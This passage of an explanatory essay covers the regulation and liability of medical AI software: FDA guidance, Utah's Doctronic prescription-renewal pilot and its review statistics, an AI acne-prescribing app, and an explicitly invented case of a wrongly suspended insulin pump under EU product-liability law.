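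The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance, which is not legally binding, still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a professional may not have time to review the software's reasoning.

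Most injury claims fall under state law, and two patients with the same injury may have different chances in court because the FDA allowed their devices onto the market by different routes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks many state claims about a device's safety, except claims that the company broke equivalent federal requirements. Manufacturers generally have less protection from state claims when the FDA cleared a device because it was similar to an earlier one.

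### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In a pilot programme, Utah plans to let software decide whether to grant patients' requests for prescription renewals. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that checks the patient's identity and existing prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The programme initially covered about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it excludes controlled substances, and the state later removed butalbital and flecainide.

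Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

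Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, and neither doctor would agree with about 22 of them. In the second phase, the software can send renewals directly to a pharmacist. The company plans to check 10 per cent of cases, which would include only about two of the 22. Some of the others might be harmless, and a pharmacist can still refer a renewal to a doctor, but the patient would probably have the drug before anyone reviewed the decision.

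The method behind the 97 per cent figure also favoured the software. Apparently only renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and automation bias may have influenced them. In a stronger test, independent doctors would decide the same cases without seeing the software's answer. The state has started an independent review.

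Doctronic's software did not renew prescriptions in the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors considered 31 per cent of those refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the software to approve more. That might spare patients needless delays, but it would also lower the threshold for renewal, so the company should measure both wrong refusals and wrong renewals after any change.

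Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of drugs and must approve the move. This is better, because a good record with one group is weak evidence about another. Still, even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors.

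The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page published about three months after the launch, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also says outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the software, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Doctors objected to how the state made the decision. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the head of Utah's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. Eleven members of the licensing board asked the state to halt it. The pilot's oversight board had five members, all AI specialists and none of them doctors. The state has since set up a working group with the licensing board.

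Federal oversight is less clear. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press (AP) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. But the pilot's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves the right of anyone harmed to seek compensation from the company. Doctronic must also report complaints and known harm to the state. The state's FAQ says that companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and that every prescription must name a licensed doctor.

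That name gives patients an accountable person, but the doctor could be blamed for a prescription they never saw, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Whether the blame would be fair depends on whether the doctor could set the software's rules, inspect its decisions and suspend it. A doctor with those powers is in a similar position to one who writes standing instructions for nurses.

Utah has since gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that chooses among eight acne creams and gels for new patients. A doctor must approve the app's choice in advance for each of the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes by itself for another 400, and a doctor reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. Starting with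 acne creams fits Utah's policy of demanding more evidence when harm would be more serious or harder to undo. A monthly check is reasonable for a drug whose usual side effect is dry skin, but would be much too late for one that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

### An invented case of a wrongly suspended insulin pump

Suppose a woman in Germany gets a new insulin pump and glucose sensor, made by different companies, in March 2027. One night at 11 pm, the sensor sticks at 65 milligrams per decilitre while her glucose is 190. The pump stops delivering insulin and sounds an alarm, but she sleeps through it. By 7 am she has ketoacidosis. She spends four days in hospital, and her losses come to €20,000. The pump's log contains 96 identical readings.

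The woman had agreed to automatic suspension, but that does not make her responsible for a faulty sensor. A manufacturer should also expect users to be asleep at night. A court might reduce her compensation if she had knowingly kept using a recalled sensor.

Her doctor's liability would depend on fault. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have prescribed the same equipment, chosen the same settings and explained the alarms in the same way. The doctor took no part in that night's decision and would probably not be liable, unless, for example, the clinic had received a recall notice and failed to pass it on.

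The sensor maker has the weakest defence. A glucose sensor that sticks at one value for eight hours does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the new directive, the woman would not have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

The pump maker could argue that its product responded correctly to a reading of 65. But under the directive, the court also considers the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the pump. A sensor fault is foreseeable, and a person's glucose level hardly ever stays exactly the same for eight hours. The woman's lawyers could argue that the pump should have recognised the fault, sounded a louder alarm and eventually returned to a low programmed rate. The company might reply that restarting insulin during a real low could kill someone. Experts would then have to compare the risks of the two designs.

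If both products were defective and contributed to the injury, she could claim the full €20,000 from either company, and the companies could then divide the cost. In the United States, the result would depend on the state and on how the devices reached the market. Many states would limit each company's payment to its share of the fault.

She would need the pump's log, and ideally the sensor, to prove her case. People normally throw a sensor away when they replace it, and hospital staff may remove one when they admit a patient. If nobody keeps the sensor, each company can blame the other's device, and the log may be the only evidence of which one failed.
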